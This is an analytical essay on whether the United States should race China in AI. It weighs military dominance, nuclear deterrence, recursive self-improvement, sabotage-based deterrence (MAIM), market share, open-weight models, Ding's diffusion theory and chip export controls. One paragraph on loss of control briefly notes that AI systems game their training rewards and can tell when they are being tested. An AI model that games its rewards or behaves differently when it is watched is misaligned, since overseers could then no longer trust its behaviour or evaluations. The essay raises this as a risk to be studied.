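Americans who want their country to race have an answer to doubts about China's intentions. AI could one day make a single country so powerful that the others have to obey it, they say, and by the time China's intentions are clear it may be too late to respond. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries have military and political power.
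2. The country in front can turn its lead into lasting dominance.
3. China would use that dominance in worse ways than the United States would.
4. The United States can keep its lead.
5. Keeping the lead should therefore outrank other aims.

### A modest version and a strong one

The modest version of the argument is that the United States should avoid falling behind militarily. Anyone who expects AI to matter to armed forces, as radar and satellites did, can accept this without believing in superintelligence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) attacks most talk of an AI race but agrees that if China develops better drones, the United States needs drones and defences that can counter them.

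In the strong version of the argument, the United States must reach superintelligence first because whoever comes second may never catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the West could make up elsewhere for trailing in an ordinary military technology, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, but must not trail in superintelligence. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made this a policy proposal by asking Congress for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI.

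Most politicians hadn't yet accepted the strong version. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observed that Washington's main aim was a general technological advantage over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) falls between the two versions. The company warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. But it also thinks transformative AI may be close, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous".

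### From better models to military power

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and similar technology. He expects billions of automated scientists to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the normal pace.

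Better models don't become better weapons by themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that somebody still has to find the minerals, make the parts, run the factories and train the units. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to get through production and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. The largest gains may go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient, and Fearon thinks a country's ability to do this depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

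This objection is weaker for hacking, which needs no factory. According to Anthropic, a government can put a new skill in finding software flaws to use within weeks, and the Chinese armed forces are already buying DeepSeek models for cyber operations and for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. With access to Anthropic's own Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But they were using the model for defense, so it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a tool. Fearon thinks mutual hacking could even make peace slightly more likely, since commanders who can't trust their own systems have more reason to avoid starting complicated operations.

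The modest version of the argument assumes only that AI will matter a good deal in war, which this evidence already supports. Those who hold the strong version have to show that AI would give the US enough of an advantage to defeat China, which, unlike Iraq in 1991, has nuclear weapons.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A country that can still destroy a few of its attacker's cities is very hard to conquer or coerce. Katzke and Futerman therefore count a military advantage as decisive only if it lets a country defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

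Fearon doubts this, and his chapter is the most detailed case against it. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. To take made-up numbers, suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance against each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all of them with a probability of

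0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To be 95 per cent sure of getting every one, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per target. AI might well improve the odds, but Fearon doesn't see how it could reliably estimate them, because no real-world testing is possible.

The defender can also make the job harder. Fearon's long list of countermeasures, published by Perry World House, includes decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, and missiles that change course at random. Submarines could hide in Lake Superior or China's Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy's navy. If missile defence became perfect, a government could smuggle small bombs into the other country ahead of time. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

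Economic size also matters less between nuclear powers. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can outbid the side with better technology. This would protect the United States from a Chinese superintelligence as much as it would protect China from an American one, so it weakens the fear behind the strong version of the argument.

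His critics reply that nobody can set limits on something much cleverer than people. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a possible "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people trying to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

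That is fair, but it does little to support racing. Fearon notes that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The sensible policy would then be to stop everyone from building it. He also concedes that AI could matter a lot in a war fought without nuclear weapons, for instance by helping China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. This is a reason to keep up militarily and to protect missiles and communications now.

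### Why recursive self-improvement is the hinge

The United States leads China by only months, so the strong version of the national security argument depends heavily on how much advantage a few months give. Recursive self-improvement could make that advantage far larger than it is today.

A six-month lead in AI could mean either a slightly better product or an overwhelming advantage, depending on how fast capability grows. As an invented example, suppose capability doubles every 12 months and China is six months behind. American systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones, and the ratio stays the same. Now suppose that American developers fully automate their research first, and that capability then doubles every month. By the time Chinese developers reach the same point six months later, American systems have doubled in capability six times and are 64 times as capable as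 Chinese ones.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how some people expect the leader in AI to achieve dominance. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research, and the leader's progress compounds until its rivals can't catch up. The leader then uses its AI to design and produce new weapons. Once it can easily disarm its rivals, it forces them to shut down their own AI projects, by threats or by war, which makes its position permanent.

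The argument fails if progress is slow after AI research is automated. Automated researchers still need chips to run experiments, and if chips are scarce, a million of these researchers may spend much of their time waiting. The argument also fails if progress is fast but soon hits a ceiling, because China would reach the same ceiling six months later. And if Chinese spies steal the automated researcher, the US loses its six-month lead.

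Katzke and Futerman add that a leading state is unlikely to get far ahead through gradual improvement. Its rivals would see that they were losing and have time to steal the technology or attack, and new methods would spread across borders as they did during the Industrial Revolution. A state that adopted these methods well could keep up militarily without being the first to develop them.

Developers haven't settled the matter, but they expect to find out soon. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the same process. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* distinguishes more sharply between AI that helps human researchers, which exists today, and AI that does research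 without people, which could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Current AI systems speed up work in both countries, so their success doesn't yet show that the leader will widen its lead.

### Whose dominance would be worse

Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to do their policing, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Aschenbrenner imagines a leader who has perfectly obedient robot police and never needs to fear a coup or a revolt. He says he doesn't know what the right values are and trusts systems that let people correct their mistakes, so his worry isn't simply that American values are better.

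Amodei built an alliance strategy on this belief in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported it. Amadori and colleagues quote the outcome he hoped for, an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so an official in Beijing could reasonably read the phrase as a plan for the end of Communist Party rule. Chinese strategists want a stable balance in which both sides remain vulnerable, according to Katzke and Futerman, and an American superintelligence would end that balance.

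Katzke and Futerman also doubt that American democracy would survive an American victory. A system that could overpower foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over everyone else in the United States. A race makes this worse, because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret, with no public say in how to control it. Amodei partly agrees. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he sees potential for abuse within democracies and supports new civil liberties laws to prevent it.

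The record so far gives more reason to fear a dominant China than a dominant United States. American courts, elections and newspapers can remove or openly defy the country's leaders, and China has no institutions that can do the same. But these checks work because no president or company can overpower all of them at once, and the strong version of the argument assumes a technology that would let somebody do so. The comparison therefore favours the United States most clearly when the lead is modest, and less clearly as the power at stake grows.

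### Whether the lead can last

The argument that the US can stay ahead rests mainly on compute. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would probably fall within those years. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could lock in a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that more compute allows more experiments, so an advantage in chips should lead to an advantage in methods.

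Espionage could undo much of this. Aschenbrenner, one of the strongest advocates of the United States winning, thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily get into American AI companies. He wrote that someone could pass on the key ideas behind a new model in a one-hour call, and that a thief who stole the trained model wouldn't need them. He also expected China to be good at building power stations for huge data centres, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

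In his chapter for Perry World House, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and that by 2025 Anthropic had only recently claimed to be safe from sophisticated attackers who don't work for governments. Companies could secure their laboratories much more tightly, though even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman also warn that extreme secrecy might drive away talented researchers, and that moving everything to a few guarded sites would give an enemy an easier target.

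Aschenbrenner considers two years a healthy lead and says that two months would leave no margin for safety. The measured lead, roughly four to eight months, is much closer to two months. Washington also hasn't done everything he expected it to do to extend the lead. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics, and that export controls were loosened, contrary to his expectations. The United States can probably stay ahead for now, but it is much less certain to stay far enough ahead to do what the strong version of the argument requires.

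### Whether the lead should come first

Aschenbrenner argues that a country needs a lead to have time to make AI safe. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion and use the time to make sure it can control its AI. With a two-month lead, it would almost certainly press on, for fear that China was about to do the same. He considers an early treaty fanciful, because either side could break it secretly and win within months. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

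Rendall and colleagues object that nothing in this plan makes the leader use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which talks of "global AI dominance", would do so. Aschenbrenner also doesn't explain why China would wait until it had lost. He grants that a country about to fall permanently behind would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres. This is a serious problem for his plan, which depends on making China fall behind.

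Even so, he is right that a narrow lead is dangerous if both countries are already racing. The lead is then worth protecting as a means to safety, but it loses much of its value if the effort to extend it uses up the time it was supposed to provide.

### How racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the strong version's premises that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that a country racing to build it would face three dangers in turn: its rivals could attack before it finished, it could lose control of what it built, and the people who controlled the system could take over the state.

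They describe a dilemma about war. If China can spy on an American project, it can keep pace, and the United States gains little by racing. If it can't, it has reason to attack before the project succeeds. They consider three ways out and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might try to hide the project, but its data centres, electricity use and hiring would reveal it. China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

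An attack of this kind would be a preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be too weak later. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to military force. The game is weak evidence of what governments would do, though, because its players didn't risk losing real cities.

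Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or may be unable to destroy a rival's programme. It is also hard to picture either country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as much. Brundage worries that the balance in AI could shift within weeks, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and the doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

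Rendall and colleagues' paper of October 2026 describes three risks, including war and the United States being overtaken. A declared race might persuade Beijing to put far more money, chips and spies into reaching superintelligence, and China would then be a formidable opponent by Aschenbrenner's own account. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no government could be confident of winning, partly because its own generals, spies, scientists and politicians would judge the uncertainties differently.

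The remaining risk is loss of control, which has no close parallel in earlier arms races. Developers train AI by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Today's best models can also often tell when someone is testing them, which makes it hard to know how they will behave afterwards. A race leaves less time to solve these problems and makes it harder for the two countries to work on them together. Katzke and Futerman argue that the strong version's assumptions raise the danger. An AI able to defeat every army would be the worst system to lose control of, and it would have to improve so fast that methods of control might not keep up.

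A rational government might still take the gamble, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't. If officials think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. But if they think it would be about half as bad, the two choices are roughly equal. And if inspections could cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, restraint would be better even for officials who think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, so an imperfect agreement could still be worth having.

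These arguments weaken the strong version much more than the modest one. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, China has less reason to start a war over American AI, and the United States has less reason to race. If he is wrong, the gains from winning the race are enormous, but so are the dangers of pursuing them. Either way, an army can buy better drones and defend its networks without a crash programme to build superintelligence.

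### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people who accept that superintelligence could bring dominance want to stop any country from reaching it alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Their opposition to a Manhattan Project for AI is surprising because Schmidt chaired the commission that helped make the AI race official US policy in 2021, and Wang founded the defence contractor Scale AI.

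Under MAIM, each power watches the others' AI projects and sabotages any bid for dominance. A power could start by secretly corrupting a rival's work, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Since everyone expects this, nobody makes the attempt. AI Frontiers defends the idea by arguing that promises won't be enough. Russia, for example, wouldn't feel safe just because Americans said they would use superintelligence peacefully.

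The main practical difficulty is knowing when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that rivals must be able to detect some level of progress early enough to stop it before it leads to superintelligence. Automated AI research could be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because the data centre running it might look the same from outside as it did before. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that the rules of a confrontation over AI would be far less clear than those of the Cold War. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, or attack an ordinary commercial project if it doesn't.

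Sabotage also becomes more dangerous as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. Each side would then have to convince the other that it was willing to bomb a nuclear power to stop an AI project.

Brundage suggests that force would be less destabilizing if it enforced rules that countries had agreed on in advance. He would reserve force for extreme cases, such as a country letting AI do dangerous research without human oversight, and would have a coalition make the threat. Each government would at least know what it had to avoid, whereas under MAIM it would have to guess which of its projects a rival might consider a bid for dominance.

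## The economic argument: markets, adoption and technical standards

In the economic frame, the winner is the country whose AI the rest of the world uses and whose own economy gains most from it. Winning does not require reaching superintelligence first, and the country in second place still has a large industry. Proponents expect AI to raise output in almost every sector. They also expect buyers to settle on a few suppliers and other companies to build on those suppliers' products, which would bring the suppliers' home country profits and some influence over its customers. They conclude that the United States should sell as widely as it can while its products are still better.

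Selling AI abroad and using it well at home are different achievements, though, and a country can manage one without the other.

### What Washington means by winning

"Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards," according to the web page for the White House's *AI Action Plan*. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, read the plan as describing a winner-take-all contest between great powers. Size can also set standards in a more ordinary way, because a standard can be whatever most people build on, whether or not a committee approved it. More users attract more programmers, whose work attracts more users. For example, programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to run code on its chips, and a team that has spent years writing for CUDA has a reason to buy Nvidia chips again even if another company's are cheaper.

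The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) applies this logic to the whole technology stack. The administration wants to export American chips, models, applications and standards to every country willing to join its "AI alliance", and it considers failing to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send buyers to rivals. It also wants diplomats to resist Chinese influence in formal standards bodies, where it says Chinese companies have tried to shape the rules for facial recognition. The plan also calls for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. Its economic and security aims are compatible as long as the customers and the adversaries are different countries.

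As AI czar, David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that winning would mean American companies had about 80 per cent of the market in five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If Huawei had 80 per cent, he said, America would have done something "very, very wrong". MeriTalk, a government technology publication, quotes him using a different measure, 80 per cent of global compute. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes his colleague Sriram Krishnan as saying that "the metric is market share", but notes that this share is hard to calculate.

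Sacks's two definitions of winning can give opposite results. If Nvidia supplied 80 per cent of the world's compute but its customers used it to run Chinese models, he would have won by one definition and lost by the other. Some American cloud companies already offer Chinese models on Nvidia chips.

### Selling the whole stack

Trump ordered the export programme on the day he published the plan. The aims of *Executive Order 14320* (White House, 2025) include getting American technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

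Companies take part by forming a consortium and offering a package that covers every layer, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects packages, and American diplomats offer them to foreign governments from a "menu". According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, the chosen consortia get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Salesforce's package combines its cloud and business software with models from Salesforce and other companies.

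The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency in charge, opened applications only in April 2026, more than eight months after the order. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout. The agency had received 78 applications by July, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, after renaming the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". From 30 November, companies could also apply to support a single deal without offering the full stack, which may suit buyers who don't want an entirely American system.

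The clearest results so far come from separate deals between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement by Washington to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Everyone involved must control physical and remote access and check who the customers are.

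Four days before that announcement, the same department had tightened the rules elsewhere. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from its Bureau of Industry and Security, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents that meet reporting requirements. Making it harder to sell to five large or fast-growing economies suggests that the department does not put market share above all else.

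### Why Chinese companies give models away

In a report on the rivalry, JPMorganChase describes the American approach as a bet on the most capable models and the Chinese approach as a bet on wide use. Within China, the AI+ initiative aims to put AI into most of the economy by 2030. China already has many machines for AI to run. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 34,000 in American ones, though most industrial robots still follow fixed programs.

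Abroad, Chinese developers compete mainly through open-weight models. Giving away a model that was expensive to build makes commercial sense for several of them. Alibaba can earn money from its cloud when customers run Qwen there. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of foreign users can let them run its model on their own chips. Businesses that would never send their data to a company in China may be happy to run a Chinese model on their own servers. Releasing a model openly also builds a reputation for a developer that few foreigners had heard of.

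Chinese models also benefit from lower prices. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the RAND research institute, found that they cost one-sixth to one-quarter as much as American ones. They add that most individuals never notice the difference, because they use free versions. Price matters more to businesses. Anthropic charged $5 to $50 per million tokens of output in mid-2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article cites an estimate by the bank UBS that about 60 per cent of companies had limited their AI spending. Many now use "routing", in which software sends hard tasks to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model, often a Chinese one.

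The strategy's weakness is that popularity doesn't bring in much money. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware may pay its developer nothing. Z.ai, for instance, still had little revenue in 2025, although people around the world used its models.

The White House wrote in the Action Plan that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that the American and Chinese governments' plans both now call for open models, a shift for the United States from its reliance on closed ones.

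### Which country has the market

Each country is far ahead on some measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them. Chu (2026) reported weekly model use on OpenRouter in a Global Times article, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | What it misses |
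|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI (Stanford AI Index) | 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | Much state funding |
| Visits to chatbot websites (Wang and Siler-Evans) | August 2025 | About 93 per cent | At most 7 per cent | Downloaded models |
| Open-weight downloads since late 2023 (Lambert and Brand) | March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion | Closed models |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Chu) | 5–11 October 2026 | 19 trillion | 87 trillion | Direct sales by developers |

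American private investment has since more than doubled. The Chinese figure understates the country's total investment because the state supplies much of the capital. In March 2025, for instance, Beijing announced a venture fund meant to attract almost 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other technologies. Even so, the exclusion of state capital cannot fully explain a gap of about twelve to one.

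The usage figures conflict because they describe different customers. Most people who visit a chatbot's website want a finished product, and they mostly choose ChatGPT or another American service. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, points out that web traffic leaves out organizations that download an open model and run it themselves. Download counts can overstate use, because automated software tests fetch the same small model repeatedly. They can also understate it, since a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers counts only once. Lambert and Brand still find that other measures agree with the download figures. By February 2026, 70 per cent of new models adapted from the open-weight models they track were based on a Chinese one.

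Many researchers also choose Chinese open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of research papers on language models, found that Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single model family.

OpenRouter's figures need the most care. Chinese models handled more than four times as much text as American ones, but Chu's total for the week is 172 trillion tokens, of which about 66 trillion are assigned to neither country. Chinese models therefore handled close to half of all tokens, and about 82 per cent of those Chu assigns to the two countries. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* noted in September that Chinese models led in volume even though they were less capable. Volume is also a poor guide to revenue, since a token from the best model can cost many times as much as one from a cheap model.

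Chatbots can gain and lose users quickly. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese chatbots' share of website visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months. By August, American chatbots' share was back to about 93 per cent.

Political restrictions limit access to both markets. China blocks ChatGPT, and since August 2023 its regulators have applied special rules to generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse Chinese customers. American restrictions on Chinese models are narrower. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and some federal agencies imposed similar bans, but these don't stop private companies from using Chinese models.

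### How much leverage a market share gives

A large market share gives a country leverage only if its customers would struggle to replace what it sells. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons. When it restricted their export in 2025, some carmakers had to halt production within weeks, and the threat of wider restrictions helped persuade the United States to agree to a trade truce that autumn.

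The United States has used technology in the same way. In 2019, after Washington restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei's phone sales outside China collapsed. But the restrictions also weakened future threats of this kind, because Huawei built its own operating system and Chinese officials had another reason to replace American technology.

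AI models are much easier to replace than rare earths. Many developers, including DeepSeek, accept requests in the format OpenAI designed, so a business can often switch by changing a few lines of code. An American company set this standard, and doing so made it easier for its customers to leave. Open-weight models offer even less leverage, because nobody can withdraw a copy a customer has already downloaded. If Beijing cut off a country that relied on Qwen, that country would lose future versions but keep the one it had.

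Chips and data centres do give Washington leverage, because it can refuse Qatar's next shipment and Qatar would have trouble finding 300,000 comparable chips elsewhere. That leverage will shrink if Huawei learns to make good chips in large numbers for export.

Market share might also bring influence over what people read and believe. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, and ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues that this has not put foreign users off. People who use DeepSeek's own app get the censored answers, but a company can try to remove the censorship from an open-weight model, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

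Countries' alliances may also shape whose AI they buy, rather than the other way round. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models gained most in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. Conner, the head of a software company, cites Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 49 per cent in Cuba. Belarus and Cuba were on poor terms with Washington long before DeepSeek existed, and OpenAI doesn't officially serve either. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that embassies' promotion of AI affects what ordinary users choose, though it may matter for large government contracts. The claim that market share brings political power is therefore fairly strong for chips and data centres but weak for models.

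### Jeffrey Ding and the case for spreading AI at home

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by using a technology widely, which they can do without inventing it or dominating its export. He disputes the older leading-sector theory, in which a country gets ahead by being first to dominate an important new industry and earning high profits while others catch up.

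Ding argues that this misses how general-purpose technologies work. Electricity and computers raised productivity across hundreds of industries, but only after decades of redesigning machines, workplaces and training. The country that gained most had many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to each use, rather than only a few brilliant inventors.

Some arithmetic with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a country's gain in productivity is the share of its economy that uses AI multiplied by the average gain where AI is used. If one country has better models that raise productivity by 12 per cent, but only 30 per cent of its economy uses them, it gains

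0.30 × 12 = 3.6 per cent

A country whose AI models raise productivity by 10 per cent gains 6 per cent overall if 60 per cent of its economy uses them. A rival with better models but only 30 per cent adoption would need those models to raise productivity by 20 per cent to match that gain.

Ding tests his theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, and to the mechanics who could build and repair it, than to the cotton mills that historians often credit. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but fewer people with the mechanics' practical skills.

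In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading economy. American manufacturers had learned to make interchangeable parts with machine tools, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. US colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and professional societies agreed on common sizes for parts such as screws.

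Japan is his most useful case, because the older theory predicts the wrong result. By the late 1980s Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors and led in consumer electronics. The United States stayed ahead, although many Americans had expected Japan to overtake it. American businesses used computers more widely, and American universities trained many more people in software.

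If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of four to eight months in models would matter much less than how widely hospitals, factories and small businesses use AI over the next 20 years. Export controls and secrecy would also matter less, and technical colleges would matter more. In 2023, Ding found that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it did much better on measures of invention than on measures of how widely its economy used new technology. He was therefore more doubtful about China's prospects than admirers of AI+ might be.

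The American record on adoption is respectable at best. The White House admits in the Action Plan that slow adoption, particularly in large organizations, is the main bottleneck. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) covers Microsoft's September report on generative AI use in 147 economies, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the main results for the second quarter. About 33 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 70 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, 64 per cent in Singapore and 18.8 per cent worldwide. The United States ranked 21st. Sacks blames attitudes, and called Western pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" at Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026).

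China is hard to place on the same scale. About half its population had tried generative AI by mid-2026, but that figure may include many people who don't use it regularly. Neither count measures whether people became more productive, which is what Ding's theory is about.

The comparison with earlier technologies could fail in several ways. AI may spread faster than electricity did, since a company can start using it without rebuilding a factory. It may also reduce the need for the engineers on whom Ding's theory depends, if AI agents can adapt software to each business. And if AI automates AI research, a short lead in invention could grow quickly, which never happened with machine tools. Three historical cases, each with many possible causes, cannot rule out these possibilities, but they are good evidence against assuming that the country with the best model will automatically have the strongest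 economy.

### One chip, two answers

Nvidia first shipped its H200 chip in 2024. American developers now have newer chips, but the H200 is still more powerful than the AI chips that Chinese companies make in quantity. In an example with invented numbers, Chinese buyers would get 40 units of compute from Huawei if Washington refused to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. If Washington allowed the sales, they would buy 60 units from Nvidia and only 10 from Huawei.

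In the security frame, the official should refuse the licence because it would raise Chinese compute from 40 units to 70. Chinese developers could then train stronger models, and China's armed forces could use them.

In the economic frame, the official should approve the licence because Huawei would lose three-quarters of its sales, Nvidia would earn money to spend on its next chip, and Chinese programmers would keep writing for CUDA. The two officials can disagree about whether to approve it even if they accept the same figures.

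Ding's theory makes the economic case for approving the licence less clear, because the extra 30 units would also help Chinese factories and hospitals adopt AI sooner. An official who judges success by Nvidia's sales would still approve it, but one who cares about how fast the American economy grows compared with China's might not.

The advice also depends on why Huawei sells only 40 units. If it cannot make more and has customers waiting, it would sell all 40 even with Nvidia in the market. Chinese compute would then rise to 100 units, twice the increase in the first example. Nvidia would still earn revenue, but the argument that selling chips holds back a Chinese competitor would be much weaker.

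## Chip export controls: what they restrict and what they cost

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether Nvidia may sell H200 chips to China. It has rewritten its AI chip rules many times since October 2022, sometimes to close loopholes companies had found and sometimes because the White House had changed its goals for them.

### How the controls work

The bureau first has to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. Its main yardstick since October 2023 has been total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

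TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

The H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for China. The bureau also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, because a buyer could otherwise get round the TPP limit by linking many small, efficient chips. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay under these limits, and its TPP of about 2,370 was just below the 2,400 at which lighter restrictions began.

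A company that needs a licence may still get one. Under a presumption of denial, officials turn down an application unless there is an unusual reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The bureau can therefore open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the thresholds.

Exporters need a licence to supply companies named on the Entity List, even with many goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name, so in September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of that autumn's trade truce (Federal Register, 2025).

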